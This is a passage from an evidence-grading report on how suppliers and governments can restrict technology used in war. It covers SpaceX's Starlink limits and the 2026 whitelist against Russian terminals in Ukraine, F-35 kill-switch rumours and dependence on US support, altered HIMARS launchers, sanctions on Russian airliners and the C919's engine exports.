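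The rule was hard to apply because the same connection served both purposes. Ukrainian gunners, drone pilots and commanders watched drone video together while chatting online, and soldiers told the New York Times that this had cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from nearly 20 minutes to about one minute. SpaceX can't easily tell from a terminal's position whether the people around it are calling an ambulance or directing artillery. A terminal mounted on a drone is easier to identify because it moves quickly or travels far out to sea.

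It is unclear how well the limits worked. Later that month Fedorov told a Ukrainian news site that all terminals in the country were working properly, although he acknowledged SpaceX could geofence them. By 2025 Ukrainian specialists were telling Reuters that some sea drones and bomber drones carried Starlink antennas. SpaceX may have relaxed the limits or stopped enforcing them, or those drones may have used terminals the Pentagon had paid for.

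### What the Pentagon contract could bind

The contract came out of a dispute over funding. In September 2022 SpaceX told the US Defense Department that it could not keep funding the service, which it estimated would cost nearly $400 million over the next 12 months. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, called Musk on 7 October and warned that more Ukrainians would suffer if Starlink was shut off. Musk replied that he was worried about Ukrainian offensives. About a week later he announced that SpaceX would keep paying. According to Isaacson, Shotwell was furious because the Pentagon had a cheque for $145 million ready.

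The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it had hired SpaceX to serve Ukraine, but it kept the terms secret (Defense News (2023)). Two people familiar with the deal told the New York Times that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had approved the purchase of 400 to 500 new terminals, and that the Pentagon, not SpaceX, would set where in Ukraine they worked. The Pentagon wanted them for "key capabilities and certain missions". Isaacson said that Musk had given the Pentagon control of some equipment and services because he wanted to distance himself from the war (Economichna Pravda's *Musk gives control of some Starlink equipment and services to Pentagon* (2023)).

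The new terminals made up about 1% of those in the country. A US official later put the contract's value at $23 million for the year to May 2024 (The Japan Times, 2024). In December 2024, a second contract moved another 2,500 terminals already in Ukraine onto Starshield, SpaceX's encrypted service for governments, bringing the total to 3,000 (Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield*, 2024). Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025, so the two contracts covered at most about 6% of them. It is not public whether the Pentagon also sets the boundaries for the additional 2,500.

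Most of the other terminals depended on ordinary subscriptions. Poland had bought about 25,000 and was paying to keep them connected, and by 2025 it had spent about $89 million in total. A subscription obliges SpaceX to provide service, but its customer terms allow it to restrict that service. Any rights the subscription creates belong to the paying customer, which in these cases was the Polish or US government. The Ukrainian soldiers who used these terminals, and their government, had no contract of their own for them that they could enforce against SpaceX.

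A contract can fix a price, a period and an area, and make it costly for the company to back out. After the Crimea story broke, Frank Kendall, then the US Air Force secretary, told reporters that without that kind of assurance, commercial systems are "not something we can rely upon in wartime". But SpaceX still operates the satellites, and damages awarded a year later don't restore a military unit's connection when it needs it. NASA faced a similar problem in 2025, when Musk threatened on social media, during a quarrel with President Trump, to decommission the spacecraft that takes American astronauts to orbit. Musk took the threat back, but NASA's lawyers had to consider whether it counted as notice of termination.

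A contract also does little to reduce dependence on a single supplier when the buyer needs to renew or expand it. Even the Pentagon, one of SpaceX's largest customers, disputed higher Starlink prices during the war with Iran (Reuters, *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war*).

### The threat in the minerals talks

Until 2025 the main worry in Kyiv was that Musk would restrict Starlink against the US government's wishes, but in February 2025 the threat reportedly came from the government itself. American negotiators were pressing Ukraine for access to its critical minerals, and President Zelenskiy had turned down a first proposal from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Shalal and Roulette, in *US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*, cite three sources who said the Americans then raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink.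 One of them, who had been briefed on the talks, said the subject came up again when Zelenskiy met the US envoy Keith Kellogg, and that Ukraine was told it faced an imminent shutoff unless it reached a deal.

Musk called the report false and accused Reuters of lying, but offered no evidence (Goncharova, *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal*). His denial is some evidence about whether SpaceX was preparing a shutdown, but much weaker evidence about what the negotiators said, since none of the accounts places him in the room. The White House and the Defense Department did not immediately comment. The threat is in the second grade of evidence, and its most specific part, the imminent shutoff, comes from a single source.

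It is also unclear how Washington would have cut off the service. The Pentagon could have ended its own contracts, but that would have affected at most 3,000 terminals. Poland's digital minister pointed out that Warsaw had a commercial agreement to pay for Ukraine's service (UNN's *Musk calls Reuters' information about US threats to cut off Starlink*). To stop the terminals Poland paid for, Washington would have needed either a legal order binding SpaceX or Musk's cooperation. Musk was then leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, so his cooperation seemed more likely than it had under Biden, and the Ukrainians could not be sure that SpaceX would resist.

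No shutdown followed, and Starlink was still serving Ukraine that July. In March Musk had written that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". He also promised never to do so, but for most of its terminals Ukraine had little more than that promise to rely on.

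## What happened when SpaceX cut off Russian forces' terminals in 2026?

Russian troops also came to rely on Starlink, although SpaceX offered no service in Russia. In February 2026 the company cut off most of their terminals in Ukraine at the Ukrainian government's request. Both Musk and the government acknowledged the shutdown, so the evidence that it happened is in the top grade. Its effect on the fighting is much harder to establish.

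### Smuggled terminals on the front line

Evidence that Russian forces were using Starlink dates from 2024, according to The Insider's *No connection*. Importers brought in terminals without SpaceX's consent and activated the accounts in the names of front people in third countries. TechSpot describes a black market in Central Asia. A shop in the occupied town of Kreminna had been selling terminals to soldiers since 2024, dev.ua reports, and Ukrainian troops eventually found Starlink at almost every Russian position along the front.

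SpaceX blocked the service inside Russia, but terminals started working near the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press (2026). Russian units could therefore buy terminals abroad, carry them through Russia and switch them on at the front.

Russian forces at first used the terminals much as the Ukrainians did, to share drone video and direct artillery. Late in 2025 they began mounting them on attack drones. A satellite link resists jamming and lets a distant pilot steer the drone in real time. Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, published videos of strikes 50 to 250 km behind the front. It also set up a system for hitting moving vehicles on the highway between Pokrovsk and Dnipro, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). On 27 January 2026 a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger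 train in the Kharkiv region and killed six people, one of them a serviceman.

### Why SpaceX needed a whitelist

Even a geofence much finer than Starlink's cells could not have separated the two armies, because small groups of Russian infantry were slipping between Ukrainian positions. Pulling the boundary back from the front would also have hurt Ukraine, whose drones used the service over occupied land. The Washington Times (2026) noted that a blanket blackout was impossible because both armies were on the same network.

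SpaceX could have blocked individual Russian terminals only after identifying them. An account in a foreigner's name was weak evidence that Russian forces were using a terminal. The Insider estimates that only half of the roughly 200,000 terminals in Ukraine had come through official channels, so many Ukrainian soldiers were also using terminals obtained unofficially.

With a whitelist, Ukraine only had to identify its own terminals, and nobody had to recognise the Russian ones. SpaceX had no good way to compile such a list itself, so it depended on Kyiv, which had no means of enforcing one.

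### From the speed limit to the cut-off

SpaceX's first measure, in place by 31 January, was a limit on how fast a terminal could move and stay connected. The Insider gives the limit as 90 km/h. The War Zone's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* cites a range of 75 to 90 km/h, just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones that Russia had been fitting with terminals. The limit could stop a drone without affecting a terminal in a trench, and SpaceX didn't need a list of terminals to apply it.

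On 2 February Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's defence minister, announced the whitelist. His ministry said that "only verified and registered terminals will be allowed to operate in the country" (quoted in Brodkin, 2026, *Russian drones use Starlink, but Ukraine has plan to block their Internet*).

Some reports confuse the speed limit with the whitelist. The Washington Times wrote that Musk announced on Monday 2 February that he had begun deactivating all unauthorised terminals, and quoted his post saying that SpaceX's steps "have worked". TechSpot dates the post to 1 February, before Fedorov announced the whitelist, so Musk was almost certainly referring to the speed limit.

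Sources also differ on the date of the mass disconnection. Figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited in Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*, show traffic falling sharply on 4 February. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, from the Polish research institute OSW, gives 5 February. *'Catastrophe' for Russia as forces lose Starlink access across front line* (Post, 2026) places the wave of alarmed Russian messages after Musk shared a registration guide, shortly before 3 a.m. Kyiv time on the 5th. The Russian military channel Two Majors wrote that a massive failure had begun "yesterday evening". The accounts are consistent if the terminals started dropping out on the evening of 4 February and most troops at the front noticed overnight.

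### The burden of registering

Ukrainian soldiers submitted their terminals for registration through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system. They could register a privately owned terminal without handing it over to their unit. Civilians registered theirs in one visit to a public service centre, and companies could also apply through the state's online portal. The government gave the scheme a legal basis with a cabinet resolution.

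The procedure was simple, but users had only two or three days between the announcement and the cut-off. Ukrinform's *Verified Starlink terminals operational as Russian access blocked* reports that officials updated the list once a day and that Fedorov told people whose terminals were still offline to wait. A Ukrainian soldier told Politico that the block had disconnected some unregistered military terminals too. Fedorov's adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov admitted this but said that the vast majority of users had registered in time and that the block caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems. Beskrestnov helped run the scheme, so he had reason to play down the problems it caused.

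The best independent measurement suggests his account is too optimistic. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the company Kentik, found that Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75% and then stayed at 25–30% of its earlier level. Militarnyi took this as a sign that Russia had found no way around the block. But the figure covers all users in Ukraine, so if hardly any Ukrainians lost service, Russians must have generated about three-quarters of the traffic before the block. That is hard to believe, because Ukraine had received around 100,000 terminals through official channels alone. Some of the missing traffic probably belonged to Ukrainians who registered late or never did.

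### Why nobody did this sooner

Kyiv and SpaceX cut off the Russians little more than a week after the train attack, but about two years after evidence of the diversion emerged. Technical limits explain little of the two-year delay, because SpaceX could already refuse service to an account.

The risk to Ukraine explains more of the delay. A whitelist introduced in 2024 would have endangered the Ukrainian army's communications, and nobody had a reliable inventory of the terminals it was using. At that stage, Russian forces used Starlink mainly to talk and watch video, which helped them catch up with an advantage Ukraine already had. Once they were using it on drones that could hit trains and supply lorries far behind the front, the risk of disrupting Ukrainian units looked more acceptable.

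An earlier shutdown in Myanmar was technically easier. In October 2025 Lauren Dreyer, a SpaceX vice-president, announced on X that the company had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres there, where criminal gangs force trafficked workers to defraud people online. The compounds were at known, fixed sites and SpaceX had no ally inside them to protect, so it could choose which terminals to disable by location alone. SpaceX still acted only after months of publicity, including a letter to Musk from the US senator Maggie Hassan that July. In both countries the company could have stopped the misuse well before it did.

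### What changed at the front

Ukrainian officials made the boldest claims. Beskrestnov called the cut-off a "catastrophe" for the Russians and said assaults had stopped in many areas. A spokesman for Ukraine's 118th brigade said Russian fire had noticeably weakened and intercepted messages showed panic, even though the Russians had known the block was coming (NV's *Russian battlefield operations crippled after Starlink service cut*). The partisan group Atesh claimed that friendly fire had killed a Russian assault group of 12 after it lost communications. The War Zone could not verify this claim.

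The General Staff's figures are weaker evidence that the cutoff reduced fighting than they seem. The General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day from 2 to 8 February. But the average for January and February was about 180 a day, so 1 February was unusually violent and the following week was close to normal. The drop also came two days before the mass disconnection.

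Russian complaints are better evidence because they embarrassed the writers' own side. The war correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had "rolled back to 2022". Another, Vladimir Romanov, reported that most command posts had no video feeds and were reaching their soldiers over radios that the Ukrainians could monitor. A mobilised soldier who runs a popular channel was slightly less pessimistic, comparing the situation with early 2023. Some of these writers had an incentive to make things sound desperate, since volunteers were raising money for replacement equipment. Russia's defence ministry, which had an even stronger incentive to play down the damage, said the loss had not affected its drone forces. A senior signals officer claimed that only a few units had ever used Starlink, mostly to mislead the enemy. Pro-war bloggers ridiculed both statements.

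Ukraine also regained territory, 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February according to Euromaidan Press. The Insider describes the operation, in the Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk regions, as Ukraine's most successful since the summer of 2023. A more cautious estimate for part of that front was 49 square kilometres. The estimates may differ partly over what counts as retaken. DeepState, a Ukrainian group that maps the war, held that Russia had never fully controlled some of the places Ukraine was said to have retaken.

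NATO officials and independent analysts linked Ukraine's advance in the south to the cut-off. But Ukraine had also moved large contingents there, and some of that movement must have begun before SpaceX acted. A Ukrainian spokesman for the southern front said that drone attacks there fell by as much as 15%, but *Starlink Shutdown Blunts Russia's Newest Battlefield Advantage* (2026) notes that this coincided with a change in the weather and a Russian regrouping. Elsewhere, OSW recorded continuing Russian gains in the same week. Troops captured Shakhove after months of fighting, moved closer to Sloviansk and retook parts of Kupiansk. Those advances would have stalled if the shutdown had paralysed Russian command everywhere. It more likely slowed Russian units across the front and mattered most in the south, where Ukraine had enough fresh troops to exploit it.

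The effect on long-range drones is clearer. When The Insider published its account, Rubikon had posted no new videos of strikes deep in the rear since the start of February. Ukrainian soldiers also noticed that Molniya drones had stopped attacking supply routes in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Rubikon could have withheld videos, but the soldiers' observation is also consistent with fewer long-range strikes, and there was no quick replacement for a satellite link on a small moving aircraft.

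### How Russian forces adapted

Within days, Russian soldiers went back to field telephones and radios, many of them civilian Chinese models. They also laid fibre-optic cable and set up chains of Wi-Fi antennas. All of these took more work than a Starlink dish and exposed the people installing them. Ukrainian drones attacked the new lines and antennas, and Militarnyi reports growing casualties among Russian signallers. A Ukrainian officer near Lyman, quoted in *'Don't believe in fairy tales'* (Post, 2026), described listening to Russian drone pilots who now had to pass on information by radio. He expected the advantage to fade as the Russians expanded their alternatives to Starlink.

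According to Beskrestnov, by 9 February Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals for its Yamal and Express satellites and was making more use of mesh networks, in which drones relay control signals to one another. The satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, which delays the signal. Russian users complained that the dishes were large, expensive and easily knocked out of alignment by wind, and that the connection was sometimes barely good enough to send a message. Ukrainian observers could also locate a headquarters by its big dish. One Ukrainian expert expected only the higher levels of command to keep full internet access, whereas previously almost "every trench" had shared the same information. Ukrainians estimated that the Russians would need up to six months to rebuild their command chains.

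Others tried to get back onto Starlink by paying Ukrainians to register terminals in their own names. Ukrainian officials said that Russians were also blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals. One Russian drone channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. When Ukraine catches someone doing this, it blocks every terminal that person has added. A Ukrainian hacker group also offered fake registration services, through which it collected the locations of nearly 2,500 Russian terminals and almost $6,000 in fees. After the whitelist, regaining access depended on identity fraud rather than radio engineering, and Ukraine's police and security services could do much more to stop fraud.

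Russia's longer-term answer is Rassvet, its own low-orbit satellite network. Test satellites had been in orbit since 2023, before the cut-off, but losing Starlink made the project urgent. Gutterman, in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground*, judged that faulty satellites and a shortage of ground terminals could delay it for years. By October, analysts quoted in *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026) believed Russia was already using the small, partly broken network to steer drones over the front. Ukrainian military intelligence said in November that Russia was using it for military communications (Flynn, 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). SpaceX's block had by then held for nine months without a known mass bypass, but Russia had found a partial substitute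 for one of Starlink's most important uses.

### The speed limit reaches Ukraine

The measures against Russia also created a new weakness for Ukraine. The speed limit applied to all ordinary terminals, whoever owned them, so SpaceX exempted Ukrainian military users through special Starshield accounts. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that the exemption failed on the night of 13 to 14 October. Drones across the combat zone began losing their connections at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, and at least three units reported regular losses at 75 km/h. The lower speeds are close to the limit SpaceX had introduced against the Russians, which suggests that somebody had withdrawn the exemption. By 15 October the terminals worked at up to 160 km/h.

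Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order had come from inside the White House. They said Defense Department leaders had received a message that Ukraine's Starshield service needed to be slowed. The Trump administration was then pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) includes a senior American official's carefully worded denial that "the president" had made any such request. The White House didn't answer when asked about other members of the administration. Musk said that decisions on Starshield belonged to the US military or the president. No published legal order explains the restriction. The case is in the second grade of evidence, though the vendor pointed to its government unusually directly.

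On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry announced that speeds above 400 km/h were possible again, and credited President Zelensky's "firm stance" and direct talks (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). But the change either didn't last or didn't reach everyone. In mid-November two soldiers told Cook that the 160 km/h limit was still in place (Cook, 2026, *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits*). Zelensky said that interceptor drones lost contact with their operators above that speed and could not catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones, which were getting through to electrical substations. If he is right, a limit introduced to protect Ukrainians from drones was making the attack drones harder to stop.

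SpaceX told Kyiv that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical fault, but Zelensky did not believe it. Germany was reportedly paying for the service under a contract that runs until April 2027, but that gave neither Berlin nor Kyiv control over the speed limit. The dispute was still open on 2 December, when *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that Musk insisted he had restricted only Starlink. Zelensky had appealed to both SpaceX and the US government because neither admitted imposing the limit.

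## Do exported aircraft and weapons contain a kill switch?

Nobody has published evidence that an exported Western fighter contains a kill switch. A government that wants to weaken a customer's air force rarely needs one, because modern aircraft depend on parts, software and data from the country that made them. Unlike a Starlink terminal, a fighter can take off without contacting its maker, so it can still fly at first if the supplier cuts off support. How fast its capability declines depends on what the supplier withholds.

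### The F-35 rumour

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that the American company Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. Rumours that Washington could disable it remotely have circulated for years. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) links the return of these rumours to the abrupt American cut-off of aid and intelligence to Ukraine in March 2025. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then asked whether their countries' jets were at risk. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German company that works with Lockheed, told the newspaper Bild that the kill switch was "more than just a rumour".

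Official denials followed quickly. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that the Americans could ground the jets. The Swiss defence ministry said nobody could block them from outside and Switzerland needed no consent to use them in its own defence. On 18 March the F-35 Joint Program Office, the Pentagon body that runs the programme, said "there is no kill switch", as quoted in Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*. By then two allies had publicly said they were reconsidering which fighters they needed, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

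These denials are less independent than they look. Lockheed responded to journalists with an email referring them to the Belgian and Swiss statements. When a member of the lower house asked about the switch, the Dutch government relied on the programme office's assurance (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Nordkamp (GroenLinks-PvdA) aan de Minister van Defensie*, 2025). It also conceded that it did not have the source code for all its American weapons, and a buyer without the code can hardly rule out a hidden function by inspection. But the people alleging a switch have produced no evidence that others can examine, so the claim belongs in the lowest grade of evidence, "alleged or denied".

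Dependence on American support is much better documented. In the same answers, the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that the Netherlands had full control over how it used its American weapons, except that if the United States blocked spare parts, this would affect both their use and how long the Dutch could keep them running.

### What an F-35 needs from the United States

An F-35 cut off from American support would still fly the next morning, but its data on the enemy would be the first thing to go out of date. Before a mission, ground crews load a mission data file that lists the radars and missiles the aircraft may meet and how to counter them. The planning system uses such data to plot a route around air defences, and a pilot flying without it is easier to detect and shoot down.

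Allied specialists can write these files themselves, as an Italian team has done, but American policy requires them to work inside the United States (Aronson, *Italians produce first F-35 MDF*). They work at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Foreign customers pay the full cost, may not run independent tests outside the continental United States, and must leave certain functions to American citizens (350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, *F-35 PSC*). A US Air Force squadron took over the work in May 2026 (DVIDS, *350 SWW activates 337 EWS, Inactivates F-35 PSC*, 2026). An ally shut out of Eglin could keep using its last file, but the file would become less useful each time an opponent changed a radar.

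The next loss would be the logistics network, ALIS, which a successor called ODIN is gradually replacing. It orders parts, tracks the condition of every component and delivers software updates. Each squadron has a server that connects to a national server, which connects to a single global one. The US Congress's audit agency, GAO, warned in 2016 that a failure at one of the upper levels could take the entire fleet offline, because the network had no backup.

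The programme's head at the time, Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, flatly rejected that. Defense News' *Could connectivity failure ground F-35?* (2016) explains why both sides were partly right. A squadron can work offline and store its data for about 30 days, and mechanics can keep records by hand, as they do for older jets. Nobody in that dispute described a timer that would ground the aircraft on day 31, so ALIS does not appear to work like a renewable licence. But a squadron that replaces a part eventually has to report it through the network, or suppliers won't know to send another.

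How long the jets lasted would depend on spare parts. GAO's *F-35 Program* describes how F-35 customers draw spares from a global pool that the Pentagon owns and the main contractors manage. Many of the electronic boxes are sealed for export-control reasons and must go back to designated facilities for repair. A buyer could not easily smuggle in replacements, because few other machines use similar parts and the tolerances are very tight.

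Spare parts are scarce even for the American fleet, which has full support. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2025 American F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions only 44% of the time, down from 67% in 2021. They could perform all of their missions 25% of the time. Late software for newly delivered jets explains part of the fall, but parts were already short in 2022, when the aircraft could not operate about 27% of the time because they lacked a spare (Air Force Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023)).

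No government has published a tested timetable for how a fleet would decline without support. Mission data would probably stop improving at once, paperwork and orders would back up within weeks, and jets would then drop out one by one as components failed. Mechanics would likely strip some aircraft to keep others flying. A country with a large stock of parts in its own warehouses could delay the loss of jets.

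Before it took its jets, Israel negotiated the right to operate them outside ALIS, install its own software and do heavy maintenance at home, though it still needs parts from abroad. No other customer is known to have such terms. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British think tank RUSI, doubted that mission data should be the allies' main concern, because an air force that also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications and munitions would be in trouble whichever fighter it flew.

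### Could a buyer "jailbreak" the jet?

In February 2026 Tuinman said on a Dutch podcast that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". Jailbreaking a phone removes the maker's restrictions so that it accepts outside software. Trevithick notes in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (2026) that Tuinman gave no details and may have been speaking figuratively.

A member of parliament had asked Tuinman whether such a jailbreak was technically possible, whether the purchase contracts allowed it and whether the cabinet would do it. Tuinman had left office by the time the reply came in March from his successor, Derk Boswijk. Boswijk (2026), in *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen*, answered none of the three questions directly, saying only that Tuinman's remark concerned a very unlikely situation and that he had not been advocating a breach of the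 F-35 agreements. Two other members asked what a cut-off of parts and maintenance would cost the Dutch economy, and Boswijk declined to speculate (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Boon en Wilders (beiden PVV)* (2026)).

Even a successful jailbreak would solve only the software problem. The operator would still need canopies, engine parts and up-to-date data on Russian radars, and the jailbreak could provoke the cut-off it was meant to survive. The Melitopol looters had an easier task, because a harvester with cracked software can run on ordinary fuel and copied parts.

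### Turkey's undelivered jets

In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, one of its partners, from the F-35 programme, mainly because Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. Turkey never received the jets and parts it had already paid for, and its companies lost their place in the supply chain.

The United States did not have to disable the aircraft, because it still had them. On 4 December 2026 the Pentagon said again that it would not sell Turkey the F-35 while Turkey kept the S-400 (Onalert's *Yπουργείο Άμυνας ΗΠΑ* (2026)). This refusal has protected the jet's secrets by keeping the two systems apart, but after more than seven years and two changes of administration, it has not achieved its aim of getting Turkey to give up the missiles.

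### Eight days without American data

The pause that revived the F-35 rumour was itself a denial of support. On 3 March 2025, days after a hostile meeting between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and intelligence sharing with it. It restored both on 11 March (CSIS's *Can Ukraine Fight Without U.S. Aid?*). According to OSW's *Americans suspend military aid to Ukraine. Day 1105 of the war* (2025), the aid would reportedly stay frozen until Trump decided that Ukraine was committed to peace talks in good faith. The administration did not need a sanctions law or court order to stop giving away its own weapons and information.

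It also cut off some commercial satellite images. Ukraine had been receiving images from Maxar, an American company, through a portal that the US government pays for. On 7 March, Maxar confirmed that the government had suspended the Ukrainian accounts. The satellites and Maxar's other customers were unaffected, and Ukraine could still seek images from other suppliers. The suspension belongs in the top grade of evidence because both the government and the company acknowledged it. *Europe's push to reduce US reliance is reshaping the defense space market* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes how American limits on satellite data in recent crises have alarmed European governments.

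The third measure affected Ukraine's F-16s, older American fighters donated by European countries. The jets carry a jamming pod, the AN/ALQ-131, which interferes with enemy radars by transmitting on their frequencies. When the Russians change frequencies, someone has to identify the new signal and reprogram the pod. An American team had helped with this, but David Axe reported in Forbes that the help had stopped. He stressed that Washington could not simply turn the jets off (RBC-Ukraine's *US partially stops support for F-16 fighters in Ukraine* (2025)).

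The pods kept working with their existing settings, but the Ukrainians worried about how soon those settings would go out of date. A Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist told Johnson, a defence journalist, that Ukraine had to stay ahead of Russian changes and would now be "behind, blind and hobbled". Boianivska (2025), in *U.S. freezes F-16 technical support for Ukraine*, reports Axe's suggestion that French Mirage 2000 fighters could partly fill the gap.

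The evidence for the jamming cut-off is thinner than the amount of coverage suggests, because RBC-Ukraine, Boianivska and Zona Militar all relied on the Forbes article. The cut-off belongs in the second grade, reported by sources. Nobody has publicly linked the loss of an aircraft to it, and eight days may have been too short for the jamming settings to become useless. The help had evidently resumed by the time Axe wrote *Will Trump Stop Ukraine's F-16s From Jamming Russian Radars?* for Trench Art. That article warned that another White House ultimatum could end the help.

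The intelligence cut-off probably did more immediate harm. Ukrainian troops were then losing their foothold in Russia's Kursk region, and some blamed the lack of American warnings and targeting data. But Russian drones had already been attacking their supply road for weeks, so the cut-off explains at most part of the defeat.

The pause worked quickly as political pressure on Ukraine. At talks in Jeddah on 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States lifted the suspension the same day. Russia did not accept the ceasefire. The episode also shows that denying support can have a fast military effect, because an army notices within hours when data stops arriving, even though a missing spare part may not matter for months.

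### The altered HIMARS launchers

HIMARS is a truck-mounted American rocket launcher that can fire either a pod of guided rockets with a range of roughly 80 km or one larger missile, ATACMS, with a range of about 300 km. The United States began sending Ukraine launchers and guided rockets in June 2022 but held back ATACMS because President Biden feared that strikes deep inside Russia would widen the war.

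In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal, citing American officials, reported that the Pentagon had secretly modified the 20 launchers it had sent to Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles. The change would have stopped Ukraine from using ATACMS even if another country had supplied them. The Pentagon did not publicly confirm the change, so this report places the case in the second grade.

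If the report is right, this was the closest thing to a built-in restriction in any of the weapons Ukraine received. Technicians made the change before handing over the launchers, so it was not remote disabling. The limit was hard to evade because it didn't depend on a network or a signal that could be jammed. The launchers still fired the shorter-range rockets. But the Pentagon could not adjust the limit remotely when its policy changed.

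The policy changed within a year. In October 2023 Ukraine fired its first ATACMS, at airfields in occupied territory. Either someone had reversed the modification or the missiles came from launchers that never had it, such as the tracked M270s that Britain and Germany had donated. Washington then controlled how Ukraine used the missiles by granting or withholding permission. It allowed strikes inside Russia in November 2024, but in August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Pentagon review procedure had been blocking them again for months. Ukraine had reason to comply even when its launchers could fire the missiles, because it depended on the United States for more.

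The Journal's HIMARS report also casts doubt on one of the Dutch government's assurances. In March 2025 Tuinman told parliament that he knew of no example of the United States restricting weapons it had supplied, whether by software locks, geofencing or dependence on its supply chain. The Journal had published its report more than two years earlier, and the reports of F-16 jamming had appeared two weeks before he spoke.

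### Russia's airliners after 2022

The largest test of withholding support involves civil aircraft. When Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian airlines relied on Boeing and Airbus jets for most of their traffic. The EU and the United States banned exports of aircraft and parts within days. Boeing suspended parts, maintenance and technical support on 1 March 2022, and Airbus followed the next day. Both companies announced the suspensions themselves, so there is no doubt about who acted or on what legal ground.

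The jets kept flying. Foreign leasing companies owned more than 500 of them and had until late March to end their contracts, but Russia passed a law letting its airlines register the aircraft at home and keep them, and over 400 stayed. The first losses fell on the lessors and their insurers, which spent years in court over who should bear them. In June 2025 the High Court in London awarded AerCap, the biggest lessor, just over $1 billion.

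By August 2022, Reuters reported, Russian airlines were stripping some jets for parts, including a nearly new Airbus A350, to keep others in service. The government had advised them to do this so that most of the foreign fleet could last until at least 2025. Airlines also got parts through intermediaries. Reuters later found customs records for at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts that reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023 through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, China and Kyrgyzstan.

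These methods seem to have worked for several years, judging by passenger numbers. Russian airlines carried about 111 million people in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and almost 112 million in 2024. The closure of foreign airspace explains much of the 2022 dip. Traffic slipped again in 2025, when a shortage of aircraft constrained airlines and Ukrainian drones repeatedly forced airports to close.

The newest aircraft fared worst. In October 2024 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo-family jets were idle, mainly because of their Pratt & Whitney engines. Russian workshops could not do the inspections and repairs those engines needed, whereas older Boeing 737s and A320s use engines that mechanics worldwide know well. This fits Rogoway's view that advanced systems degrade faster without support.

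The effect on safety is harder to measure. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, counted 161 incidents in 2023 and 208 in 2024, but the count depends on what passengers and local media report, and airlines were also flying more. In September 2023, a Ural Airlines A320 with a hydraulic fault ran short of fuel and landed in a Siberian field. Everyone survived. By the end of 2025, investigators had not blamed missing parts for any mass-casualty crash of a Western airliner in Russia, but sanctions aimed at the Russian state still put passengers at risk.

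A ban on parts degrades a fleet slowly, so the state that imposed it can also offer to lift it in exchange for concessions for years afterwards. In September 2025 the United States lifted its sanctions on Belavia, the airline of Russia's ally Belarus, which allowed it to buy components for its Boeings. Belarus released 52 prisoners at the same time.

### The C919's engines

China's C919 is a single-aisle airliner meant to compete with the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A320. Its maker, Comac, has no domestic engine ready for it and buys the LEAP-1C from CFM, a joint venture between America's GE Aerospace and France's Safran. Because GE makes part of the engine, the US government can stop its export.

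The United States suspended some export licences for China in late May 2025, during a trade dispute in which China was restricting rare-earth exports. The Commerce Department acknowledged the suspensions, and unnamed sources told journalists that they covered engines for the C919. In early July, after the two governments had reached a truce, the United States told GE that it could resume shipments. Restrictions on chip design software were lifted at about the same time.

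The suspension lasted around five weeks and covered engines that Comac had not yet received, so it threatened future production of the C919 but did not ground aircraft already in service. Its effect on the outcome is difficult to separate from that of China's mineral restrictions, since each side was withholding something the other needed. China had reason to see the truce as proof that its restrictions worked.

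### Iran's F-14s after 1979

Iran has gone the longest without the manufacturer's help. In the 1970s the Shah's government bought the F-14 Tomcat, then among the world's most capable fighters, and received 79 before the 1979 revolution made Iran an enemy of the United States. American technicians had left and an embargo had ended deliveries of parts by the time Iraq invaded in 1980.

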